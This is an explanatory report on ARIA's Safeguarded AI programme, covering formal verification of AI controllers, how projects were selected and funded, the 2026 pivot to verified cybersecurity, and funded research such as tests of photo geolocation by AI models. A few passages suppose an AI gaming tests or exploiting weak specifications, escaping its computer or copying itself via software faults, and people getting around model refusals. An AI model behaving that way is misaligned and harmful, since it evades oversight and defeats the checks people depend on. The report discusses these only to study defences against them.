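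Proving even fairly simple properties of ordinary software has taken specialists a great deal of work, and neural networks are harder. ARIA's theorists hoped for a language that could handle a network with 100 million parameters, but the largest AI models have more than a thousand times as many.

The design avoids some of this difficulty because the proof is about the controller, not the huge model that produced it. A network that runs a battery can be fairly small. Developers can also train it to be easy to verify, and when a proof fails, they can add the situation that caused the failure to the training data. With a backup controller, the gatekeeper only has to check what might happen over the next few moments.

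Another option is to replace the network with ordinary code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark described a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool extracted the algorithm the network had learned and rewrote it as code. Tegmark's team then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones the network had never seen. Tegmark called this a toy example, and addition is unusually easy because people already know the right algorithm. Nobody knows a short program for recognising a pedestrian, and there may not be one.

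The main reply in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, however, was that AI would learn to do the specialists' work. Dalrymple and colleagues proposed to train an AI on mathematics and computer science alone. It would translate theorems from ordinary language into formal language, try to prove them, and learn from each proof that the checker accepted. Because the checker accepts only valid proofs, the AI would get reliable feedback without a person having to read them.

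### What better AI mathematicians change

That prediction has held up well. AI systems are far better at mathematics than they were in 2024, and they can write many of the formal proofs that used to require specialists. In its 2026 thesis, ARIA counts on AI agents to produce formally verified work quickly. The objection that proofs would always require too much human labour is much weaker now than it was in 2024.

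But the objection about scale still applies. A better mathematician can find a proof faster, but no proof of safety exists if a large network behaves dangerously in some rare situation. Even if the network is always safe, proving it might require going through an impossibly large number of cases. Developers may need simpler controllers as well as better provers.

Better proofs do very little to reduce the risk that the world model is wrong. In the battery example, a perfect prover could reduce the first part of the risk from 0.1% to zero, but the overall bound would fall only from 5.1% to 5.0%. To lower it further, somebody has to test the gauge, measure how quickly the battery charges and find out what else could go wrong. AI can help to write a model and check it for contradictions, but a consistent model can still describe the battery incorrectly.

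The objection about specifications is as strong as before. AI can now suggest more cases to consider, but people still have to decide whether cutting off the town is acceptable.

Better provers therefore help most where people already know the world model and can state the specification. Software comes closest to meeting both conditions, because engineers designed the rules that a processor follows, and "no outsider can read this memory" is much easier to define than "nobody comes to harm". Hatfield-Dodds welcomed the use of AI to write verified software, but didn't think it could substitute for work on AI safety or compete as a replacement for general-purpose AI. In its August 2024 call for applications, ARIA had deliberately concentrated on physical systems instead, because it thought the AI community already considered verified software possible and valuable. Less than two years later,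 ARIA made cybersecurity a focus of the programme.

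## How ARIA chose the teams for Safeguarded AI

ARIA was funding the parts of one design, whereas AISI's Alignment Project invited researchers from eleven disciplines to contribute to a broad subject. ARIA therefore judged proposals partly by how well they would fit together. It also gave the programme director, David Dalrymple, most of the say over which teams to fund.

### From thesis to award

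An ARIA programme starts with the director's thesis. ARIA invites feedback on the thesis through workshops and public requests, then issues calls for particular pieces of work, according to ARIA's *Reporting and policies*. For Safeguarded AI, the theory call came first, in April 2024, because ARIA thought most of the thesis depended on progress in the mathematics. Calls for the other parts followed over the next year.

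ARIA normally asks first for a concept paper of up to three pages, and tells applicants whether a full proposal looks worth writing (ARIA, 2024). The director and at least three other experts, two of them from outside ARIA, then score the full proposals and meet to discuss them. The director proposes a complete set of projects and defends it at an internal meeting. ARIA's chief executive gives the final approval.

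The outside experts only advise ARIA, so none of them can reject a proposal or put one through, and there is no pass mark. Overall scores are judgements, not sums or averages of the scores on each criterion. ARIA expects proposals to "spike", which means they can be very strong on some criteria and weak on others. The Alignment Project, by contrast, required applicants to pass all five of its criteria.

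Choosing a whole set of projects also makes it easier to fund long shots. Suppose five mathematicians each have a one-in-eight chance of proving something the programme needs, and their chances are independent. A reviewer who takes the proposals one at a time sees five probable failures. A director who funds all five has a nearly even chance of at least one proof:

1 − (⅞)⁵ ≈ 49%

### The theory call

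ARIA did not require concept papers for theory proposals. The *Safeguarded AI TA1.1 Proposal Guidelines* (2024) limited proposals to four pages, which had to cover the known technical risks and what the applicants would work on if ARIA turned them down. Applicants also had to define their problem with "formal criteria". When asked what that meant, ARIA said it wanted the theorems applicants hoped to prove, stated as they would appear in a successful paper.

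ARIA listed six criteria:

- **Worth shooting for:** the project adds something unique to the programme and could be transformative, at a reasonable cost.
- **Differentiated:** nobody else is already funding or developing the same approach.
- **Well-defined:** the plan is clear and feasible, and has a sound scientific basis.
- **Responsible:** the team has identified the main ethical, legal and regulatory risks and can deal with them.
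- **Intrinsic motivation:** the team knows the problem deeply and wants to solve it.
- **Benefit to the UK:** applicants abroad have to show how Britain would gain, and ARIA compares them with the next best British proposal.

No team had to solve the whole problem, but each had to work on a part that was "plausibly critical" to the design. ARIA said it would seriously consider approaches quite different from Dalrymple's, but probably not ones that clashed with probabilistic or causal modelling. It was also willing to pay people to make videos and tutorials about the more obscure mathematics.

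If a problem turned out to be the wrong one, or too hard, a team could switch to another after discussing it with the director. This is clearer than the Alignment Project's rules, which don't cover what happens when a conjecture turns out to be false.

ARIA planned to survey the teams confidentially twice a year about how well the others collaborated. It wanted to approximate each team's *Shapley value*, a measure from game theory that divides the credit for joint work. To calculate it, list every order in which the teams could join and average what each team adds when it arrives. Suppose one team designs a modelling language and two others each build a proof checker for it. The language and either checker are together worth £6 million, and a second checker adds nothing. There are six possible orders:

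- The language team adds £6 million unless it arrives first, which is true in four orders, so its value is £4 million.
- Each checker team adds £6 million only if it arrives immediately after a language team that came first. This happens in one order, so its value is £1 million.

Duplicated work therefore earns little credit, even if it is excellent. Nobody could assign such figures to real theorems, but ARIA's choice of measure shows how much it cared about the parts fitting together.

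The first phase ran until September 2025. ARIA planned a smaller, year-long second phase, in which one researcher would lead the writing of a dissertation-length definition of the programme's mathematical languages.

### What ARIA asked of the machine-learning organisation

For the original TA2 (machine learning), ARIA wanted to create an institution. In April 2025, it offered a total of £1 million to up to five teams, each with one or two full-time staff, to spend three and a half months planning the institution. One organisation would then receive £18 million to do the work by the end of 2027. Teams that missed the first phase could still apply for the second, and ARIA warned that it might fund nobody.

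ARIA's criteria were the team's technical ability, the quality of the proposed organisation, the team's knowledge and motivation, and the benefit to the UK. ARIA allowed up to 50 pages for the final application. The answers to its technical questions could take up to 10 of them, and the answers about the organisation up to 40. The main requirements were:

- **A British non-profit.** Companies and universities could set up an affiliated non-profit with its own board, but couldn't host the work themselves.
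- **An independent mission.** The board's only task would be to make sure that decisions about developing and releasing the technology served humanity.
- **World-class security.** Outsiders must not be able to steal the models or learn the key ideas behind them.
- **Other funders.** The organisation needed at least £3.6 million from elsewhere, which the funders could make conditional on ARIA's award.

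Applicants also had to explain how they would stop a later restructuring or spin-off from separating the technology from its mission. The question was topical because OpenAI, which began as a non-profit, was reorganising its for-profit business at the time. ARIA said it didn't know the best structure, and reserved the right to share one team's general ideas about governance with the others.

Some of these demands were in tension. Outside funders would supply at least a sixth of the combined money and might want influence over an organisation meant to be independent. ARIA asked applicants how they would prevent such influence. A new team also had only 14 weeks, from the opening of the second phase to its deadline, to design the organisation, raise the £3.6 million and line up senior staff.

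In the first phase, teams could discuss their plans with Dalrymple and Yoshua Bengio, the programme's scientific director. ARIA required at least three expert reviewers besides the director for the £1 million round, but only two for the £18 million award, though the larger award's selection process included interviews and outside reviewers could attend the final selection meeting. ARIA never made the £18 million award because it changed course in November 2025, as its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced.

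### The awards up to November 2025

The sums in this table are ARIA's budgets, which can differ from what it paid.

| Part of the programme | Teams funded | Budget for these awards | Budget for a later phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| TA1: theory | 22 | Up to £3.5 million | £1.9 million |
| TA1: social processes | 6 | £3.4 million | No figure |
| TA1: software | 3 to 6 planned; still choosing in April 2025 | £14.2 million | None |
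| Original TA2 (machine learning) | "A handful", at most 5 | £1 million | £18 million |
| Original TA3 (applications) | 9 | £5.4 million | £8.4 million |

ARIA had expected to fund only 10 to 16 theory projects. If the 22 it funded shared the £3.5 million, they received about £160,000 each on average. Some awards were much smaller, such as a 12-month Safeguarded AI grant of £51,560 to an individual (ARIA, 2024).

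ARIA (2024) planned to fund ten application teams, but the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) gives the number as nine. The teams included companies that might sell a product and organisations that might use one. According to ARIA, two to four groups would go on to build full systems.

ARIA's list of the six social teams includes lawyers, economists and specialists in public deliberation. Markus Brill at Warwick studies how to combine people's conflicting preferences about safety. Cullen O'Keefe's project is about AI that follows the law. ARIA also wanted the social teams to look for weaknesses in how the machine-learning organisation would decide what to release.

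ARIA held back about half of the money in the table for later phases. It also kept the option to stop the software work after a year, according to Innovate UK Business Connect. This limited the cost of a mistake. When ARIA cancelled the original TA2 (machine learning), it had offered teams only £1 million of the £19 million planned for it.

### Three theory projects

Alessandro Abate's project at Oxford is called "Formal certification of AI agents in the world". Abate has helped develop software that finds certificates automatically. One part of the software proposes a certificate, another looks for a state in which the certificate fails, and the first part uses that failure to propose a better one.

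Take the grid's emergency battery again, with its ⅔ chance of gaining a unit of energy each minute and ⅓ chance of losing one. If the program first proposes the danger score (0.4)ˢ, where *s* is the energy stored, the average score a minute later is:

(⅔ × 0.4 + ⅓ ÷ 0.4) × (0.4)ˢ = 1.1 × (0.4)ˢ

The score rises by 10%, so the checker rejects it. If the program tries (0.6)ˢ next, the score falls by about 4% and the checker accepts it. This certificate shows that a battery starting with ten units has at most a 0.6% chance of ever running out. The best possible certificate gives a bound of 0.1%, so the program might keep searching. For harder problems, the proposed score can be a neural network.

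**Certifying behaviour over time.** Mirco Giacobbe at Birmingham works on "Supermartingale Certificates for Temporal Logic". A *supermartingale* is a quantity that doesn't rise on average, like the danger score above. *Temporal logic* is a language for statements about time, such as "whenever the battery falls to 10 units, it eventually gets back to 20".

Proving that something eventually happens needs a different kind of certificate. For the battery, it could be the number of units still missing, 20 − *s*. This falls by an average of ⅔ − ⅓ = ⅓ each minute. A battery with 10 units therefore gets back to 20 in an average time of at most:

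10 ÷ ⅓ = 30 minutes

A grid operator needs both kinds of certificate, because a battery that never runs out but never recharges would be of little use in the next emergency.

Vanessa Kosoy of ALTER, an Israeli non-profit, led "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety". Kosoy's wider research is about what guarantees are possible for an agent that has to learn about a world too complicated for it to model exactly. Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed one approach in which the agent considers a set of probability distributions and chooses the action with the best worst case.

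Suppose the grid agent has two plans for a storm. Plan A would supply 95% of homes if the weather model is right but 60% if it is wrong. Plan B would supply 85% if the model is right and 80% if it is wrong. If the agent has no idea how likely the model is to be wrong, it chooses plan B, because its worst case is 80% rather than 60%. ARIA had suggested such sets of distributions as an elegant way to represent uncertainty that nobody can quantify.

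This type of theory is about learning agents in general, like the theorems on debate, and doesn't certify a particular controller. So ARIA was funding research close to what AISI later requested for the Alignment Project.

ARIA's *Funded projects* marks Kosoy's project as closed and Abate's and Giacobbe's as active. At least seven of the 22 projects are closed and at least 11 are active. ARIA had committed money only until September 2025, so a closed project hasn't necessarily failed. The active ones have presumably received an extension or a second grant.

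### One person's discretion

Dalrymple wrote the thesis, reviewed the proposals and recommended which to fund. One advantage is coherence, since a committee might have chosen 22 good theory projects whose mathematics didn't fit together. A panel that included critics of the approach might also have rejected most of them.

The selection process included no check on whether the programme's thesis was right. The first criterion was whether a project would advance the programme's goals, so a good proposal based on a mistaken idea could still score highly. The reviewers could point out the mistake but couldn't stop the award. The chief executive could stop it, though it must be hard to overrule a director on a subject the director knows far better.

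Directors must also step aside from any decision in which they have a real or apparent conflict of interest, and another director then leads the evaluation. This rule matters because the field is small. Abate, for example, was one of Dalrymple's co-authors on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which appeared while the theory call was open. ARIA's public register of directors' interests doesn't record who stepped aside from which decision.

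The ETC Group, an environmental campaign organisation, objects more broadly that ARIA's funding decisions don't require peer review. The law doesn't require it, but ARIA's own procedure includes outside experts. Those experts have no vote, which is the stronger ground for complaint.

### The dispute over American firms

In their May 2026 article, Amin and Wichers named six of the twelve US-linked companies that shared £52 million of ARIA's awards. These six received about £43 million between them:

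| Company | Award | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar VC | £10.9 million | Fellowships for AI researchers |
| Rain Neuromorphics | Nearly £9 million | Energy-efficient AI |
| Fifty Years | £7 million | Teaching scientists to start companies |
| Normal Computing | £6 million | Energy-efficient computing |
| Venture Café | £5.4 million | Networking events |
| Motif Neurotech | £5 million | A wearable device for mental health |

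None of these six awards was part of Safeguarded AI. Pillar VC and Venture Café, for example, are what ARIA calls Activation Partners, which it pays to develop talent and help research reach the market. The other six companies shared about £9 million. The article doesn't give the purpose of that funding, so it could include a small Safeguarded AI award.

ARIA replied that it funds foreign organisations to bring scientific capabilities to the UK, and that its contracts ensure Britain benefits. Normal Computing said ARIA had required it to set up a British operation, and that it had since spent about one and a half times its award in the UK. But ARIA doesn't normally take shares or intellectual property from the companies it funds. Amin and Wichers understood that it charges a royalty on inventions commercialised abroad, but found it unclear how the royalty works.

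Safeguarded AI did send money abroad. At least four of the 22 theory projects have lead organisations outside the UK: two are in Tallinn, one is in Pisa and one is Kosoy's. ARIA also awarded an £85,560 contract under the programme, without a competition, to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank (ARIA, 2024). The argument about keeping the benefits in Britain applies poorly to the theory projects, because ARIA required them to publish their results for anybody to use.

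Lack of openness is a more serious problem for Safeguarded AI. The public can see who won and, for awards above £25,000, how much they received. Campaigners used the environmental information rules to obtain the winners' original proposals for ARIA's climate-cooling programme, but those rules probably don't cover most work on AI. In its official notice for the application call, ARIA also names no body to review complaints from losing bidders, and cites the ARIA Act as the reason.

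The row over ARIA's independence grew in September 2026, when its chair, Matt Clifford, planned to stay on while working for Anthropic. Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this a clear conflict of interest in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Clifford resigned three days later but agreed to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). The awards described here came well before the Anthropic job, and ARIA's procedure gives the chair no part in choosing projects. Onwurah still wanted to see the conflict-of-interest assessments, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*.

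## How ARIA changed the programme in 2025 and 2026

ARIA's largest planned award under Safeguarded AI was £18 million for a machine-learning organisation. ARIA cancelled the competition for it just before the application deadline. By the following May, the programme also had a new director, a new thesis and a new first area of application, cybersecurity.

### The cancelled award

ARIA had wanted the organisation to develop AI that could help write world models, train controllers and prove them safe. But David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, had found every leading AI model of the previous 12 months more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, showed the same trend. Dalrymple told ARIA in an interview that many of the necessary capabilities would probably soon exist anyway, so a team to develop them was worth much less.

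The decision to stop the competition was quick. Dalrymple mentioned to Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist, and to ARIA's chief technology officer that ARIA would probably choose none of the applicants. The chief technology officer asked what would happen if they stopped the competition immediately. Dalrymple had not thought of doing that so close to the deadline. They called the chief executive, who agreed to stop it.

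ARIA published the interview on 28 November 2025 but gave no date for the decision. Its call for proposals had a deadline of 1 October, so ARIA probably decided around the end of September, unless it had extended the deadline. By then, some teams had presumably spent months on their applications.

Dalrymple was right that general-purpose models would soon be able to do much of the mathematics. However, ARIA had also wanted a secure non-profit whose board would decide which capabilities to release, and progress in AI does not create such an organisation. The most capable AI systems the programme relies on now belong to companies with their own plans.

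ARIA moved the £18 million to the programme's tools. Under the old timetable, the teams building those tools would have handed their code in August or September 2027 to the machine-learning organisation, which would have maintained it. ARIA now lists how to maintain the tools after the programme as one of its open questions.

### A new director and a new thesis

Ammann took over from Dalrymple as programme director in early 2026. The Future of Life Institute Podcast's *How to Avoid Two AI Catastrophes* (2026) still introduced her as a technical specialist on 7 January, and the May 2026 thesis names her as programme director. According to ARIA, Dalrymple decided to become a technical adviser after establishing the programme's foundations. Ammann had helped run the programme since before it began, so leadership stayed within the existing team.

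ARIA also cancelled the second phase of the original TA3 (applications), for which it had budgeted £8.4 million. The teams already working on supply chains and other physical systems could finish their projects, and ARIA considered extensions for a few that had done exceptionally well.

The new thesis differs from the original as follows:

| | Thesis of 2024 | Thesis of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Show that powerful AI can be useful under mathematical guarantees, and build agreement to use it only through gatekeepers | Make formal modelling and verification much faster and more widely applicable, so that society can better withstand attacks and failures |
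| Who uses the tools | Human experts with AI assistants, and the machine-learning organisation | Large numbers of AI agents, with people directing and auditing them |
| Technical Areas | TA1 (scaffolding), original TA2 (machine learning), original TA3 (applications) | TA1 (tooling), new TA2 (applications) |
| First applications | Physical systems such as power grids and supply chains | Cybersecurity |
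| How it would have an effect | A convincing demonstration changes what governments and AI companies are willing to agree to | Verified products, open tools for others to build on, and evidence that changes what experts think is possible |
| End date | End of 2027 | End of 2027 |

ARIA kept much of the original design. It still wants world models, specifications and proof certificates, and it still mentions controllers with a monitor and a backup as a later application. It also kept the same end date, which left only about 19 months for the new plan. ARIA expects the most important uses of its tools to come from other people after the programme ends, so even a successful programme may have few visible results by then.

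### Why international agreement mattered

ARIA says it adopted the new thesis because AI has progressed faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The faster progress explains why ARIA no longer needed to develop its own AI, but not why it gave up on gatekeepers as its main goal. If anything, AI that is good at proofs makes a gatekeeper easier to build, so progress alone could have been a reason to push ahead with the power grids.

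The lower chance of agreement fills this gap. In the original thesis, it was rational for a government or company to choose the safer route only if the others did too. Suppose ten companies can build dangerous AI, and each has a 90% chance of using it only behind a gatekeeper. If their choices are independent, the chance that all ten do so is:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

If nine out of ten AI companies use a gatekeeper, the one that refuses could still put everybody at risk, including the customers of the other nine. A verified firewall doesn't depend on this kind of cooperation. If nine out of ten water companies install one, those nine are better protected, whatever the AI companies do. So a funder that has lost hope of an agreement between AI companies has good reason to switch from gatekeepers to defences.

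In the thesis, Ammann offers no evidence that agreement has become less likely. However, ARIA adds on its programme page that it originally thought developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and that this has proved wrong. A gatekeeper in a secure facility is much less useful when anybody can get a similar model without a gatekeeper.

Dalrymple had also become more pessimistic. According to Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*, he told the Guardian that the science needed to make advanced AI reliable was unlikely to arrive in time, given the economic pressure, and that the next best thing was to control and limit the harm.

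### A toolkit for AI agents

Today's proof software was designed for people, who write proofs as text. ARIA wants to redesign it for many AI agents working on the same model at once, and for proofs that could be thousands of times larger than any so far.

Suppose one agent proves that a grid's emergency battery can always cover the loss of the largest power station. The proof assumes that the battery holds 30 units of energy. Meanwhile, another agent finds that it holds only 25 and corrects the model. If the two agents edited different text files, ordinary version-control software would merge their work without reporting a conflict, and the model would contain a theorem that may be false.

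In the design ARIA describes, a database stores the model, the specification and the proofs as connected objects instead of text. When somebody tries to combine the two changes, the database checks the proof against the new capacity and reports which condition fails. It rechecks only what the change affects. Each agent works on its own copy, so a thousand agents can try different proofs without waiting for one another. The database records both failed and successful attempts.

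The database also stores certificates with the models they apply to. When a proposed certificate fails in some state, the database records that state so that other agents can use it in their next attempt.

All this requires a mathematical language that can describe software, electronics, physical machinery and neural networks together. ARIA hopes to build it from category theory, a branch of mathematics about how objects relate to one another and combine. Circuits, computer programs and many scientific models can all be drawn as diagrams, and category theory gives rules for joining them. In its most ambitious description of the plan, ARIA compares it to the relational model that Edgar Codd published in 1970, which became the basis of most modern databases.

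People would spend their time on the specifications and assumptions, which the proof checker cannot evaluate. ARIA is therefore funding interfaces that look for odd cases, reveal hidden assumptions and show where each decision came from.

If a company submits a proof that its software is safe, the regulator also needs to know that the proof applies to the software the company actually runs. The company may want to keep its code private. ARIA suggests that methods from cryptography could help with both problems, but says they need more research.

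According to ARIA (2025), the original contracts for the database and interfaces last 27 to 30 months, so the teams should finish close to the end of the programme. ARIA hopes that AI companies will train their models with the open-source tools. A model rewarded for code that passes tests may learn to pass the tests without solving the problem. This is harder if the model has to prove that its code is correct in every case, though it could still exploit a weak specification or a fault in the proof checker.

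### What HACMS showed

ARIA's main evidence that proofs can stop skilled attackers comes from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a DARPA programme that ran from 2012 to 2017. Kathleen Fisher, who became ARIA's chief executive in early 2026, led HACMS, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update*.

The HACMS teams wrote formally verified software for real vehicles, including a helicopter that can carry a pilot. DARPA then had security experts attack it. Ammann writes in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that they could not break the verified flight-control software. It included seL4, a *microkernel*, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart. In the best-known test, the attackers started with control of an unverified program on the helicopter's computer and still couldn't reach the flight controls.

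Skilled attackers tested real vehicles, so the result is much stronger than a theorem about a hypothetical system. But it doesn't show that no attack exists, and it covers only vehicles in which specialists had spent years securing the most important parts.

That labour is the main reason few companies have copied HACMS. Verifying seL4 took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person-year. At the same rate, a million lines would take:

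1,000,000 ÷ 344 ≈ 2,900 person-years

AI could greatly reduce this. In its call for cybersecurity projects, ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark in which AI models had to write programs for 12,504 specifications and prove the programs correct. General-purpose models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, and models have improved a lot since then. But the benchmark supplies the specifications, and writing a good one for real software is often the hardest part.

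One of Ammann's own examples shows why. Researchers used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a widely used program for compressing files, in Lean. They proved that compressing a file and then decompressing it always returns the original:

decompress(compress(*x*)) = *x*, for every file *x*

This theorem is useful, but it covers only files that the compressor produced. An attacker can send a file that no compressor would produce, perhaps one designed to fill the computer's memory. To rule out such an attack, somebody has to think of it and add it to the specification.

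ARIA also funds work to measure the progress of AI provers. The software company Galois is working with the Kestrel Institute and the company Kry10 to develop Metron, a set of tests for how well AI models reason formally about code.

### The cybersecurity call

ARIA opened its £20 million call on 20 May 2026. By then, AI models were finding serious faults in well-tested software, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair faults. But Ammann points out that they also have to install each repair, which can take a long time on a power grid that cannot simply shut down, and attackers can exploit the fault in the meantime.

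ARIA argues that proofs could give defenders the advantage. Someone attacking software over a network can only send it data, and the attack works only if that data makes the software do something its designers didn't intend. If a proof rules out all such behaviour, the attacker has no vulnerability to exploit.

This argument deliberately excludes attackers who trick an employee, exploit a badly configured system, tamper with a supplier's product or measure a computer's physical emissions. ARIA estimates that 30–40% of cyberattack costs fall within its definition, so even perfect software would not prevent most of the losses.

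The call had two tracks. *Blue teams* build software and prove that it is secure, and a *red team* attacks what they build. ARIA wanted three to six blue teams, at about £2.5–3.5 million each, and one red team, at £2–3 million. No organisation could do both jobs. Each eight-week sprint has three stages:

- **Weeks 1 to 6:** The blue teams build and verify a component against a stated specification. The red team can watch everything they do.
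- **Week 7:** The red team attacks each component and writes a report.
- **Week 8:** The blue teams study the report and agree their next target with ARIA.

One of ARIA's suggested targets is software that decides which devices on a private network may connect to one another. Suppose an engineer leaves the company that runs the grid, but an attacker has already copied the access keys from the engineer's laptop. The blue team would prove that once the company removes the laptop from the network, nobody can use those keys to reach the control room. The proof would assume that the company identifies its staff correctly, so it wouldn't rule out access by an impostor the company had hired.

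A successful attack on software that has a proof would probably reveal something that the specification or its assumptions left out. These attacks add a round of experiments every eight weeks to a programme built on mathematics, and ARIA counts the results among its measures of success.

Teams must publish their specifications and proofs, but they can keep ownership of the software. If they take no steps towards using or selling it within 12 months of finishing, ARIA can give the commercial rights to someone else or require the team to release the code. ARIA also judges proposals partly on whether anyone is likely to adopt the result. This criterion makes sense because HACMS succeeded without making formal verification normal practice.

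ARIA had chosen eight projects by 15 October 2026 and later put their funding at £22 million. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Even if one of the eight is the red team, ARIA has funded more blue teams than it planned. The call had told red-team applicants to expect three to five systems at a time. Unless ARIA has enlarged the red team or staggered the work, the team has less time for each system than planned.

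The call remained open to more blue teams. ARIA had planned to review new applications about once a month but switched to quarterly reviews. According to Innovate UK Business Connect, the autumn round closed on 31 October, and applicants were due to hear by 30 November. By early December there was no public sign of awards from that round, and ARIA had warned that it might fund nobody in a given round. ARIA said in early December that it would soon confirm the dates of the next round.

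### How much of the programme is still theory

Safeguarded AI still has many theory projects. ARIA lists 15 of the original 22 as active, almost twice the number of cybersecurity projects. Many of the theory projects are highly abstract, such as Nicola Gambino's work at Manchester on profunctors, a concept from category theory.

Theory was never the largest part of the programme's budget, and its share is now small. ARIA budgeted £5.4 million for both phases of the theory work, about a quarter of what the eight cybersecurity projects received. It also told blue teams to expect computing costs of up to £200,000 per sprint on average, more than the average theory project's budget for the whole first phase.

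However, the published budgets are inconsistent. If all £18 million went to tools and the £22 million for cybersecurity was additional, the programme's known commitments would be about £69 million, but ARIA still gives the total as £59 million. ARIA may have spent less than planned elsewhere, or used part of the £18 million for cybersecurity.

The blue teams may not need ARIA's theory. Ammann invited them to use whatever AI and tools they could get, which is sensible because ARIA's own toolkit is unfinished and the teams have only until November 2027. But if they succeeded with existing proof software, they would show that AI can verify important programs without showing that ARIA's new mathematical language was necessary.

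Safeguarded AI is therefore still a programme about proofs, but most of its money now goes to engineers who build things with them.

### Misaligned AI and attacks made with AI

ARIA's cybersecurity call is mainly about people who use AI to attack computers. These attackers don't need a misaligned model, since an AI that does what a criminal asks may be well aligned with the criminal. A verified firewall is meant to stop the AI whether or not it is aligned.

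The same defences could also help against an AI with bad aims of its own. It would often have to exploit software faults, as a human attacker does, to escape from the computer it runs on or copy itself elsewhere. ARIA asked for secure boundaries that contain the damage from an attack, which work the same way whether the attacker is a criminal or the AI itself, and for better protection of the systems that run AI models.

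The proof checker should also reject any false proof from a misaligned model. But it can't protect the specification, where a model could leave a gap that people fail to notice. ARIA accepts that how much AI can help it depends partly on how well aligned the models are.

ARIA connects this work to AI safety through resilience. Dalrymple described securing critical computer systems as part of protecting the public from AI. The toolkit would also help people supervise AI agents that do long research projects faster than anyone can follow. This reasoning is sound enough, but resilience is a more modest goal than the original one, because it limits what a dangerous AI can reach without making the AI any safer.

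It also offers little protection against an AI that misuses access it already has. The grid agent that cuts off a small town doesn't have to break through a firewall, because its operators gave it control of the switches.

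## What the funded work has produced

ARIA chose its cybersecurity teams only in 2026, so older grants are the best place to look for results. The most reliable way to connect a result to a grant is to check the paper's acknowledgements, where researchers usually name their funders.

It is difficult to tell what two of AISI's schemes have produced. AISI hasn't published a list of Challenge Fund winners, so outsiders can identify that fund's results only when researchers mention it. The other scheme, the Alignment Project, is still new. AISI announced its first grants on 19 February 2026, and most projects can last up to two years. Some winners, such as LawZero and the Stanford team with the new optimiser, were already working on their ideas before they won grants, so a new paper from one of them isn't necessarily a result of the funding.

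### Working out where a photograph was taken

One of the 20 Systemic AI Safety Grants funded PRIV-LOC, a project on AI models that can identify where a photograph was taken. A stalker could use such a model to find a person from their holiday pictures. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025), partly funded by this grant, tested 25 models that accept images as well as text.

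They removed any hidden location data from the photographs. Then they asked each model to guess the country, city, neighbourhood and exact place, and to give coordinates. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had the best results overall:

| Photographs | GPT-4.1's guesses |
|---|---|
| Scenes like those people post on social media | 61% within 1 km |
| Flickr photographs, small set | 23.2% within 1 km |
| Flickr photographs, large set | 19.1% within 1 km |
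| Street views from around the world | 11.6% within 100 km |

The best model that anyone can download, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B, placed 36% of the social media scenes within 1 km.

Grainge and colleagues conclude that the models are better at identifying people's surroundings than at the broader task of locating any scene, which would be more useful after a disaster. The difference may simply be due to text, which appears in about 85% of the images in the social media set. A shop sign, for example, can identify a street. Repeating the test with the signs blurred would show how much of the difference comes from reading them.

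The scores also depend on how often a model refuses to answer. OpenAI's o3 named the right city more often than any other model, 41.3% of the time on average, but failed to give usable coordinates for a third of the images. OpenAI's o4-mini failed on 61.4%, mostly because it refused. A stalker who got around the refusals might get much better results than the table shows.

The 61% is less precise than it looks. The social media set has 1,000 images, but all 25 models' scores on it are whole percentages. That would be a remarkable coincidence with 1,000 images, so the team probably either rounded the scores or tested only 100 images. With 100, the margin of error is:

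1.96 × √(0.61 × 0.39 ÷ 100) ≈ 10 percentage points

The true figure could then be anywhere from about 51% to 71%. That range is still alarming, but it would make the ranking of the top few models meaningless, because the next two scored 60%.

The AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* describes the project's aim as developing ways to prevent models from locating people. The 2025 paper measures this risk and calls for safeguards, but its main contributions are the tests and a discussion of the dangers.

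### False claims after a crisis

Another Systemic Grant funded the Alan Turing Institute to study how AI-generated content can worsen disorder after a security incident. In early 2026, the institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security published a report on AI disinformation after terrorist attacks and similar crises. The grant probably supported the report, because the subject and the institute match, but this is weaker evidence than a funding acknowledgement.

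The researchers urged the government to write a crisis response strategy specifically for AI (Horton, 2026, *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*). They argued that existing plans can't cope with the speed and scale of AI-driven false claims and asked for clear rules on what officials should do when such claims spread.

Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises* gives the report's main count in its headline. The count is evidence that the problem is common, but it doesn't show how much harm AI added, since people spread false rumours after attacks long before they had AI. To measure that harm, researchers would need to compare similar crises with more and less AI content, or find out how many people believed the fakes and acted on them. Poland Insight also reports that AI tools have so far mostly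 confused voters rather than decisively changed election results.

The recommendation makes sense even without a good estimate of the harm, because officials have to correct a dangerous rumour quickly whether it came from a person or an AI system.

### A certificate for a pendulum

With support from the Safeguarded AI programme and a Dutch research grant, Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2024), in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, developed a way to certify machines that move continuously under random disturbances. Earlier neural-network certificates of this kind divided time into steps, which only approximates how a physical machine moves.

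The main example is a pendulum with a motor. It starts near the bottom, and a small neural network has to swing it up to a target region around the upright position while avoiding certain dangerous combinations of angle and speed. Random pushes disturb the pendulum throughout.

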